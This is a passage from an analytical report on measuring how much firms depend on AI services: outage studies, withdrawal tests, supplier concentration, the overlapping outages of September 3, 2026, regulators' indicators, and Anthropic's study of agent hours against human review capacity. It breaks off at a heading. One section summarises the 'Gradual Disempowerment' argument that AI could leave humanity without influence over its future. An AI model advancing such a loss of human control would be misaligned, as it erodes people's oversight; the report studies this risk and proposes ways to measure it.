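However, the 6% drop in activity does not mean that investors lost 6%, since an investor who waits two hours to trade may lose nothing. Cheng also told Lee that there is no need to fear that one tool's failure would shut down the market, because large institutions have several tools. The result shows that investors used ChatGPT in 2023 but is little help in measuring how much they depended on it.

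Small investors also seem to have used ChatGPT. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which their trades began to follow AI's reading of market sentiment soon after ChatGPT's release, but stopped following it during outages.

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages. But in its theoretical model, wider adoption improves markets only up to a point, after which too many traders make the same mistakes. Beyond that point, a market would work better if traders used AI less, even if each trader felt worse off without it.

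Complaints about outages are even weaker evidence. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) analyzed Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found frustration, anxiety and jokes, but people who switched to another chatbot and carried on had little reason to post.

### People who tried to work without AI

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users in South Korea to avoid language models for four consecutive working days. The ten people who completed the study wrote at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

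Some participants put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an English email without having a chatbot correct it. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI, and one had to rearrange her schedule and work overtime. A manager who counted only finished tasks would miss the lower quality and the extra hours.

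All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug." The researchers are reluctant to treat the difficulties as lost skill and instead see them as signs that people have reorganized their work around instant help. Some participants also benefited, either by understanding their work better or by finding colleagues more helpful than the chatbot.

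The study cannot show how common these effects are, because the researchers chose people who used AI heavily and depended on it. Six of the ten were students. Participants also knew that access would return after four days, which made postponing work easy. One said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, so the study missed the kind of work she most needed AI for.

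Even in this small group, how often people used language models was a poor guide to how much they depended on them. The researchers measured practical dependence with a questionnaire scored from 6 to 36. A content creator who used the models more than 20 times a day scored 16, while an English teacher who used them 6 to 10 times scored 26.

METR (2026) had the same problem of missing work in a much larger experiment. From August 2025, it paid 57 experienced software developers to work on their own projects. The developers submitted tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Among developers who had also taken part in an earlier study, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, so the same work took about 22% longer without it. Among new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

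METR thinks the true effects are larger, because many developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned this way.

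These refusals are evidence that developers rely on AI, but they don't show how much. A developer may refuse because unaided work has become impossible or only because it has become tedious. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made any inconvenience harder to accept. The experiment shows most clearly that when a test lets participants choose which work to do without AI, they will leave out the work that depends on it most.

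### What outage counts can show

Downdetector is a website where people report problems with online services. Its owner, Ookla, counts a "high-signal disruption day" when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that, in the US, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

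Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two, so the rise was largely at one company. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. A service that gains users quickly can pass Ookla's threshold without becoming less reliable.

Suppose one user in 1,000 reports a problem on a normal day. A service that grows from 20,000 users to 400,000 would go from 20 reports a day to 400. If its median over the whole period is 30, the threshold is 300, and every normal day at the end of the period counts as a disruption. Something like this may have happened with Claude, which averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, three times the February level. By contrast, ChatGPT had some of the largest spikes in reports but only two disruption days, perhaps because its usual volume was already high.

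The count shows when many people noticed a problem, which helps researchers find outages to study. Reports about Copilot came mostly on weekdays, which suggests people were using it for work. But a disruption day could involve ten minutes without service or ten hours, and the count doesn't show whether anyone's work suffered. It also misses automated use. If the broker's email sorter failed overnight, no employee would be watching, so nobody would report a problem.

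Providers' own availability figures are better for planning because they measure time. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, which means about 20 hours of disruption. But 40 half-hour failures would give the same percentage as one 20-hour failure and could affect a firm very differently. Neither measure shows dependence, because both describe how often AI fails, and a firm still has to find out what it would lose in each failure.

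### Running a withdrawal test

A firm can measure its dependence on AI by switching it off for one process and observing what is lost. It should choose the process by asking what would happen if the AI behind it stopped for a week. If the broker chose by spending instead, it would test its $2,000 writing assistants and ignore its $3.40 email sorter. A process whose work arrives from outside, such as sorting claims emails, is best because staff can't hold back the difficult cases as METR's developers did.

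Staff must be free to use substitutes during the test. The broker could first block only its current supplier, letting staff switch to another company's model, and then block all AI. The difference between the two results is the value of having a second supplier. A second supplier would not help if both had outages at the same time, as can happen when outages overlap like those of September 3, 2026.

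Some processes are too dangerous to interrupt. A hospital, for example, could have staff work through copies of last month's cases without AI while the live system keeps running. This would measure their speed and accuracy, but not how they would cope with patients waiting.

In other cases, a manager should set a limit in advance, such as a certain number of overdue claims, at which the test stops. It is better not to tell staff the exact date, because they could finish work early, and the test would then resemble an orderly withdrawal more than an outage.

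#### What to measure

The firm needs a comparison, such as another team that keeps its AI or the same team in similar weeks. Let $Y_t$ be the work that the test team completes on day $t$, and $\hat{Y}_t$ the work it would have completed with AI, judging from the comparison. If AI is off for $T$ days and the backlog takes another $R$ days to clear, then

$$\text{work lost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T+R} \left(\hat{Y}_t - Y_t\right).$$

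Including the recovery period separates postponed work from abandoned work. A task that staff finish late lowers the total on one day and raises it by the same amount on another, so only tasks that nobody ever does count as lost.

Delaying work is also a loss, so the firm should record delays separately. It should also count overtime, errors, and other work that staff dropped to help. Reviewers should check a sample of the results without knowing which team produced them, because people working without AI may quietly lower their standards.

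Some staff will break the rules by using a chatbot on their phones. Oh and colleagues excluded a participant who did not follow their study's rules. A firm should keep such people in its results and count the breaches, because being unable to comply may be a sign of dependence. It should also not expect to detect small effects. Even with more than 800 tasks, METR's estimate for new recruits ranged from 15% less time with AI to 9% more. A test on one team could show that work nearly stops without AI, but it could not detect a 5% slowdown.

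#### Why a short test understates a long outage

Suppose the broker receives 300 claims emails each working day. Sorting them by hand takes 15 hours, but its staff can spare only six hours in total. That is enough for 120 emails, so the other 180 wait. The total delay in the table is the sum of the emails still waiting at the end of each day.

| Length of outage | Emails waiting at the end | Total delay, in email-days |
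|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 180 | 180 |
| 5 working days | 900 | 2,700 |
| 20 working days | 3,600 | 37,800 |

An outage that lasts 20 times as long causes 210 times the delay. Once the program is running again, it can clear the backlog in minutes, so a manager would see no loss in the number of emails sorted that month, but would see output fall by 60% when looking only at the outage. The five-day test would take 30 hours of staff time and cause 2,700 email-days of delay, during a week in which the AI would have cost less than a dollar.

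Long outages are also worse for reasons that the table leaves out. Staff may accept a week of overtime but not a month of it, and customers who tolerate a two-day delay may leave after two weeks. The daily loss does not grow forever, though. By the third or fourth week, the broker might have hired and trained two clerks, who would stop the backlog from growing. A good test therefore tries outages of more than one length, perhaps a day and then a week, and records whether the daily loss is still rising at the end. If it is, multiplying the week's loss by four will underestimate a month's loss.

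A partial test can mislead in the same way as a short one. If the broker switched off the sorter for only a tenth of its emails, staff would have 30 a day to sort. That takes an hour and a half, well within their six spare hours, so no backlog would form even after a month. The broker might conclude that it could manage without the program. Hulten's theorem applies to a small loss like this, but the result can't be used to estimate the effect of losing the whole service. A firm with several offices can avoid the problem by withdrawing AI completely from one office, which then has to manage with its own staff.

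The broker should repeat the test, because its ability to cope without AI can change. If staff departures left only two spare hours a day instead of six, the remaining staff could sort 40 emails. The backlog would then grow by 260 emails a day instead of 180, although the broker's bill for AI sorting would be the same.

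## Measuring reliance on a few suppliers

A withdrawal test at the hypothetical insurance broker shows what the broker would lose if it alone had to work without AI. A failure at a large AI supplier would affect thousands of firms at once.

### How moderate losses add up

Suppose that 1,000 firms each lose a tenth of a day's output whenever their AI supplier fails, and that every supplier fails on one day in 100. If each firm has its own supplier, about ten firms lose output on a typical day, and almost never more than 20. The typical day's loss is about 0.1% of the group's output. If all 1,000 firms share one supplier, the group loses nothing on 99 days in 100 and 10% of its output on the other day. The average loss is the same in both cases.

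A shared failure does more harm than separate ones, because firms get through an outage with help from others that still work normally. If ten of 1,000 brokers lose their AI, they can hire temporary clerks, and their customers can go to the other 990. If all 1,000 lose it at once, the temp agencies run out of clerks and the customers have nowhere else to go. A firm that found only moderate dependence in its own test could lose much more in a shared outage.

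Most markets lie between these extremes. Let $s_j$ be the share of the group's output that comes from firms using supplier $j$, $p$ the chance that a supplier fails on a given day, and $\ell$ the fraction of output that a firm loses when its supplier fails. If suppliers fail independently, the variance of the group's loss is

$$\ell^2\,p(1-p)\sum_j s_j^2.$$

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. Economists usually express the shares as percentages, so the index is 10,000 for a single supplier and close to zero for very many small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

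### Concentration in token spending

Ramp publishes each AI company's share of spending in its token sample.

| Supplier | Share, week to September 25 | Squared | Share, week to October 23 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51.3% | 2,631.7 | 60.5% | 3,660.3 |
| OpenAI | 44.2% | 1,953.6 | 35.1% | 1,232.0 |
| xAI | 2.5% | 6.3 | 2.2% | 4.8 |
| Google | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.9% | 3.6 |
| Cursor | 0.2% | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
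| Index | | 4,594 | | 4,901 |

The October index is equivalent to 2.04 equal suppliers, down from 2.18 in September.

Part of the rise comes from prices. When calculated from token volumes instead of spending, the index rose only from 4,768 to 4,964. Ramp's figures imply that firms in the sample sent OpenAI 27% more tokens in October than in September but paid it 14% less. OpenAI's share of spending fell sharply even though its models processed more text, so the spending index is a poor guide to how much work would stop if OpenAI failed.

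The sample is not representative, and it is better evidence that spending is concentrated than it is of a trend. Because a few buyers account for most AI spending, a single large customer could have caused the whole change by moving 9% of the sample's spending from OpenAI to Anthropic. The sample's makeup is less likely to explain the high level of the index. Even if smaller suppliers really had 20% of spending instead of about 4%, and Anthropic and OpenAI split the rest in the same proportions as now, the index would still be at least 3,400, equivalent to about three equal suppliers.

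The index also doesn't show how individual firms divide their spending. In one economy, 60% of firms might use only Anthropic and the rest only OpenAI. In another, every firm might spend 60% of its AI budget on Anthropic and 40% on OpenAI. The index would be 5,200 in both. But a failure at Anthropic would cut off 60% of firms in the first economy, while every firm in the second could still use OpenAI.

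### When a second contract is a fallback

At least half of the firms on Ramp that pay for AI buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Based on Ramp's September figures, the share is at most 73%, and it would be that high only if every OpenAI customer also bought from Anthropic.

A firm that pays two suppliers may still be unable to switch between them. If the broker moves its writing assistants to a second supplier but leaves the claims sorter with the first, emails will still go unsorted when the first supplier fails. Adding a supplier can even make a firm more fragile, for example if one company's model reads a document and another's checks the result, because the process then needs both to work. The table assumes that suppliers fail independently and that each is available 99.05% of the time, the rate that Uptime Institute reported for Anthropic's API last spring.

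| Arrangement | Expected downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 21 hours |
| Two suppliers, and the process needs both | 41 hours |
| Two suppliers, and either can do all the work | 12 minutes |

The last two arrangements could produce identical invoices.

To reach the bottom row, a firm has to prepare. Ticong (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that a program tied to one company's API switches automatically only if engineers have already built that in. Coding tools may stay down until someone reroutes them. A withdrawal test that blocks only the main supplier would show whether the fallback works. By Ticong's standard, a process passes if employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their prompts or waiting for an engineer. A firm could report the share of its important AI processes that have passed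 such a test in the past three months, which would be a far better measure of its fallbacks than a count of its contracts.

A fallback supplier that works when one firm tests it under normal demand may still fail when many firms switch to it at once. In Ramp's October sample, Anthropic processed 59.8% of tokens and OpenAI 37.2%. If Anthropic failed and all its customers in the sample switched to OpenAI, OpenAI would have to handle 2.6 times its normal volume from the sample. AI companies also limit how much each customer can send. Anthropic tied an increase in its limits to new computing capacity in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, so it might not be able to raise them quickly for thousands of firms that had lost another supplier.

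### The outages of September 3, 2026

On September 3, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had outages at the same time. The table gives US Eastern times and combines Ticong's account with CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which makes Grok.

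| Company | Services | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai, Claude Code, Cowork, API | About 9:25 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| SpaceXAI | Grok on the web, in apps and through the API | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | A "routing error" |

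Ticong calculated that all three companies had open incidents at the same time for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first report until Claude's recovery. Many requests may have succeeded during that time, but some users had trouble for longer. When OpenAI closed its incident, it warned that people who control Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's records. The evidence that Google was part of the outage is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other three companies.

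Using several suppliers did not necessarily protect customers from disruption. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a log of service problems on campus, lists OpenAI's services and Claude as impaired at the same time that morning. Cursor, which resells access to Anthropic's models, had problems for two hours and 14 minutes and blamed them on "an upstream Anthropic issue," according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026).

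Nobody has shown that the three outages had a common cause. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the network company Cloudflare reported no major failures at the time. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners," meaning companies that rent its computers, but did not name them. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a suggestion from users on X that people switching from Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others', but OpenAI blamed a routing error.

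Simultaneous outages can also be coincidental. If three services were each down 0.95% of the time, independently and at random hours, all three would be down together for about 27 seconds a year, and 93 minutes of overlap would take about two centuries to accumulate. But outages may cluster in busy hours. If they all fell within the same 40 working hours each week, 93 minutes of overlap would take only about 12 years. Shared working hours can therefore make simultaneous failures much more likely, even when suppliers have no equipment in common.

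### A data center behind two competitors

A firm that keeps Grok as its backup for Claude relies on two linked suppliers. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that belongs to SpaceX, Grok's developer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) places the site in Memphis and lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user.

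SpaceX confirmed the deal when it filed to sell shares to the public, so evidence for the contract comes from both companies. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX states that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and the newer Colossus II. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total.

The failure in Memphis may also explain Claude's outage. Anthropic rents computing capacity from the company that had the failure, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, so Anthropic is an obvious candidate for one of the "compute partners." But Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether the two incidents were related. Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's chips, so losing Memphis would have removed only part of its capacity.

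Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so it creates a risk even if the machines never fail. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as reserving the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. A hospital that uses Claude is therefore indirectly exposed to a decision by the owner of an Anthropic competitor.

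Google also rents from SpaceX. According to the filing, as quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment. The quoted passage doesn't specify what Google will run on them. If Google uses any for Gemini, a firm with contracts for Claude, Grok and Gemini would have three suppliers that all rely partly on SpaceX for computing.

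OpenAI (2026) documents a failure of this kind. On July 23, some users of ChatGPT and the OpenAI API had intermittent errors over nearly seven hours. OpenAI traced the errors to botched network maintenance at an unnamed infrastructure provider, whose automatic defenses against cyberattacks then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI's customers could not have learned about this provider from their bills.

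Shared infrastructure changes the arithmetic of concentration. Let $H$ be the index written as a fraction, so that 4,901 becomes 0.49, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between failures at any two suppliers. The variance of the group's loss is then

$$\ell^2\,p(1-p)\left[H+\rho(1-H)\right].$$

With no correlation, the bracketed term is 0.49. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.745, as if firms had only 1.3 equal, independent suppliers instead of two. Nobody has published an estimate of $\rho$ for AI companies. A regulator could begin to estimate it by asking each company what share of its capacity is in each data center and how much of its service it could still provide if it lost the largest one.

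### What financial supervisors measure

Financial supervisors have more experience with shared suppliers than most, because a failure that stops several banks at once can spread to the rest of the economy. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators they could collect. The board calls a service critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations.

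| Property | Examples of the board's indicators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers listed in banks' recovery plans | Institutions usually judge for themselves what is critical |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones | Connections such as the Colossus contract are hard to see |
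| Substitutability | Cost of switching and time needed; price and performance of rival services | A model that scores well on public tests may not work in a bank's own systems |

The board also suggests measuring the share of financial assets held by institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services. This reflects dependence much better than an adoption rate does, because it leaves out casual uses and gives a large bank more weight than a small one.

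The indicators are mostly proposals. In early 2025, the board surveyed its members, and authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization responded. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. A few tried to assess how critical AI services were, but the board found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily those services could be replaced.

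The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, run one of the most detailed surveys. The Financial Stability Board gives these results:

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses implemented by outside suppliers | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model suppliers' share of all those named | 18% | 44% |

In 2024, firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material. Suppliers implemented 33% of all AI uses, which suggests that about one use in 20 was both highly material and implemented by a supplier. These are the firms' own ratings, and a firm that has never tested working without a service may rate its materiality too low.

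The 44% is far below the 98% of October token spending that went to the top three suppliers in Ramp's sample, but the British survey counted how often firms named each supplier, not how much they spent. If a bank named one supplier for a small experiment and another for its entire call center, both counted equally. The survey also covered all kinds of AI, including older fraud-detection models, and predates the latest growth in AI use. In April 2026, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank and the FCA would run the next edition that year, and that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

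The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, instead requires banks, insurers and many other financial firms to keep a register of their technology service contracts and give it to their supervisors. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan and which important subcontractors help provide the service. The registers cover technology in general, and the Financial Stability Board warns that supervisors can struggle to identify AI in such broad collections.

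Britain has a separate regime for suppliers whose failure could threaten its financial system. Once the Treasury designates a company as a critical third party, financial regulators can oversee the services it provides to the firms they regulate. An AI company could qualify, but according to Breeden, the Treasury had not designated any company as of April 1, 2026. A parliamentary committee had urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The lack of designations does not show that British banks could manage without these providers, because the Treasury was still gathering evidence for its first decisions more than a year after the rules came out.

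### Extending contract registers beyond finance

A contract register can connect a supplier to a particular piece of work, which payment data rarely do and most surveys don't attempt.

| | Payment data | Survey | Contract register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The company paid | The company the respondent remembers | The company under contract, and sometimes its subcontractors |
| Work that relies on it | Rarely visible | The respondent's opinion | Recorded for each important function |
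| Ability to switch | Not visible | The respondent's opinion | The firm's written assessment |
| Free and open models | Missed | Included if the respondent knows | Missed if there is no contract |
| Timeliness | Monthly or faster | From two weeks to two years | Depends on how often firms update it |

The register's advantage is in the middle rows, but a written assessment can be as wrong as a survey answer, since a compliance officer may tick "easy to replace" without ever having tried to replace the supplier. Supervisors could check a sample of these entries by requiring withdrawal tests, and could compare registers with payment records to find suppliers that firms forgot to list. The Financial Stability Board also notes that firms often use pre-trained models without any formal contract. A bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers may have nothing to enter unless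 the rules cover models as well as contracts.

Outside finance, the first obstacle is a lack of legal authority. Banks have a supervisor that can demand their records, but most manufacturers and retailers do not. Governments could begin with hospitals, power companies, telephone networks and their own agencies, which already have regulators or auditors.

The rules would also need a threshold for which AI services to include. A minimum price would leave out the broker's claims sorter, so a better rule would cover any AI service whose loss for a week would stop an important process. Each entry would need to name the underlying model as well as the seller, so that a regulator could tell when a customer of Cursor relies on Anthropic. Firms would also need standard names for suppliers, because a regulator can't add up entries for "Claude," "Anthropic PBC" and "AI assistant."

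Customers can't be expected to find out who owns the chips that their suppliers' suppliers rely on. Regulators could get that information far more easily from a dozen AI and cloud companies than from millions of firms, and then join it to the customers' registers. They would have to guard the combined file closely and publish only totals, because an attacker could use the file to work out which data centers to hit to stop the most hospitals and banks at once.

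## Choosing measures that warn early

A contract register shows which suppliers a firm relies on today. To prevent harm, firms and regulators also need measures that change while there is still time to respond.

### Which kinds of reliance matter for risk

Much reliance on AI is nearly harmless. A marketing team that can't write its newsletter without a chatbot will send it a day late if the chatbot is unavailable. Reliance matters for risk when many organizations can't do without the same service, when organizations hand over decisions faster than people can check them, or when they give up human roles and skills that are hard to restore.

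A shared service can be dangerous even when it is running. A hospital with no other way to process prescriptions may keep using a model after someone finds that it sometimes recommends fatal doses.

Unchecked decisions can cause harm even if the service never fails. If a bank's loan officers can review 200 decisions a day and its AI makes 150, they can review them all. If the AI makes 1,000, at least 800 take effect without review, and a fault could affect thousands of applicants within a week.

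Lost roles and skills take the longest to replace. A firm can set up a second supplier in weeks and hire reviewers in months, but it can't hire engineers with ten years' experience if nobody trained engineers ten years ago. A warning about skills therefore has to come years in advance.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss of human roles could leave humanity without influence over its own future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

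One argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human needs fairly well. They do so partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work. A government funded by taxes needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police.

If AI does that work, people are needed less, and their votes and strikes have less power. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Problems also spread between systems, since a company that grows rich from AI can use its money to influence laws. If enough systems gradually stop serving human interests at the same time, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

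One objection is that these systems restrain one another. If companies stop needing workers, for example, a government could tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for income while the government no longer needed their taxes. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The safeguard could fail in this way, but it wouldn't have to, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

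*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment on different grounds, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is a serious one, because the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to outcompete people in almost every role, even though it doesn't require a sudden leap in AI. Although data on organizations can't settle how far AI will progress, they can show whether the early steps of the argument are happening, above all whether organizations are starting to need people less.

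Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. The measure of corporate decisions is the most useful for early warning, though companies would first have to record whether a person or a model made each decision. Labor's share of GDP would probably move too late, because it could hold steady for years while well-paid employees approved AI decisions they no longer understood.

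One of their mechanisms should be visible earlier. They expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can do so. With fewer people training in those skills, replacement would become more likely.

### Four tests of a warning measure

A warning measure should change early enough to allow a repair before the harm occurs, and it should rarely give a false alarm. If a regulator watches seven measures, and each independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, at least one will give a false alarm in about 30% of months. Requiring two alarms in the same month before acting cuts that to about 4%, but it also delays the response to a real problem.

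It should be hard for a firm to improve its score on the measure without reducing the risk. The measure should also show when a trend reverses. JPMorganChase's count of firms that have ever paid for AI can't show this, because it still includes firms that have stopped paying.

### How existing series have performed

Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption was flat at 45% in November 2025, with slight declines in finance and technology. Kharazian asked whether the bubble was popping and answered, "I'm not calling it yet." He thought another surge would require better models or better ways of using them. By March 2026, adoption had reached a record 50.4% and finance had gained six points since Ramp's previous quarterly report, so the November figures had not marked a turning point.

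The Census survey gave a similar signal a few months earlier. Apollo Academy's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* reported that adoption was starting to slow among firms with more than 250 employees. Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* reported a fall from roughly 13.5% in June 2025 to about 12% at the end of August. Holmes's *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing* gave a higher June peak of roughly 15%, perhaps because Apollo's chart averages six surveys, which flattens peaks. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the decline small and perhaps temporary.

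Chance could explain much of the fall. Suppose 500 large firms answer each round, so a six-round average covers 3,000 answers. If nothing had changed, a fall of at least 1.5 points between two such averages would occur about 4% of the time. With seven size classes, the chance of an equally unusual fall in at least one would be roughly one in four.

The Census Bureau then changed its question in November 2025, so nobody could see whether the old series recovered. Under the new wording, use among large firms rose from 37% in spring 2026 to an average of 40.7% in the six rounds to early October. A lasting decline is therefore unlikely, but the data can't show whether large firms paused that summer.

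Spending per employee has an even weaker record. Late bills have already cast doubt on the fall that Ramp reported among the top 1% of firms in August 2026. Ramp noted at the time that many engineers take vacations that month, that AI prices were falling and that spending had dipped around past Novembers and Decembers. Holidays, price cuts or late bills can therefore lower this measure without any change in reliance.

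Firms' six-month forecasts in the Census survey, which Highfill and Samuels compared with later use, have done better, at least recently. In the third quarter of 2023, however, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. They overestimated growth by at least 11 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have underestimated it by 14, so the firms did at best slightly better.

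In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The firms' forecast was off by about one point, whereas assuming that use would stay at about 18% would have been off by three. Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve, in which adoption first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and then at about the expected rate. Goldschlag also found that the forecasts tracked later use well under the old question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that use at the end of June was in line with this.

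However, the late-2025 forecasts were too low for finance and professional services, where AI use is among the heaviest and a warning might matter most. Another test is retail, where the U.S. Census Bureau found in May that about 14% of retailers used AI and about 17% expected to use it within six months.

Even a perfect forecast of adoption would not show how many firms could stop using AI. The bureau could add a question on whether a business expects that, six months from now, it could work for a week without AI. Withdrawal tests at a few of the same firms could check the answers.

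### What Anthropic found about its own staff

In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published a study of how AI had changed work at Anthropic, their employer. By August, AI agents were running six hours for every hour employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agent hours first passed human hours in March.

According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Park's (2026) Korean-language summary of the study, the Anthropic researchers counted only interactive sessions that employees started, added up the time of agents working in parallel and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. An employee who runs ten agents at once for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. The ratio measures activity, so it can't be read as six times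 as much work. In the research organization, it was 19 to 1.

The study also estimated that non-technical employees as a whole would need half the working week to read what their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The last column shows how much a person could read in ten hours a week.

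| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week could get through about 40% of the output. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input.

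The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents, for example by writing instructions for them or monitoring their work, also rose from 10% to 22%, based on an AI classifier's reading of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays coverage by the Guardian, reports this as 22% of employees' time, but the study measured sessions, which vary in length.

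So far, the study has found no sign that quality suffered. It compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often programmers later deleted or reversed the two. This is reassuring, but programmers can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they notice fewer if they read less of the code.

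### Why checking may warn earlier than spending

Let $H$ be the hours that staff have for checking, $v$ the number of AI outputs they can check properly in an hour, and $W$ the number that need checking. Their checking capacity is

$$k = \frac{Hv}{W},$$

and the share of output they can check is $k$ or 100%, whichever is smaller. If $k$ falls from 160% to 110%, staff can still check everything, but most of their spare time has gone. A manager who tracks $k$ gets a warning before any output goes unchecked.

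Spending can fall while this risk grows. Suppose a firm had just enough reviewers to check all the output that needed review, and that output then grew by 37% in four weeks, as token volume did in Ramp's sample. The reviewers could then check only 73% of it. If prices fell far enough over the same weeks, the firm's AI bill would shrink while its unchecked output grew.

Reading time is a crude estimate of $W$. People don't need to read every word, since automated tests can catch many errors in code and an agent may write thousands of words of notes before giving a one-line answer. But checking a contract takes longer than reading it. A better count would cover only decisions that take effect outside the team, such as payments or published code.

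A firm can also estimate its error rate from a sample. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That may be low enough for sorting emails, but for drug doses it doesn't replace checking each decision, because one error can kill a patient.

### What one AI company can tell about others

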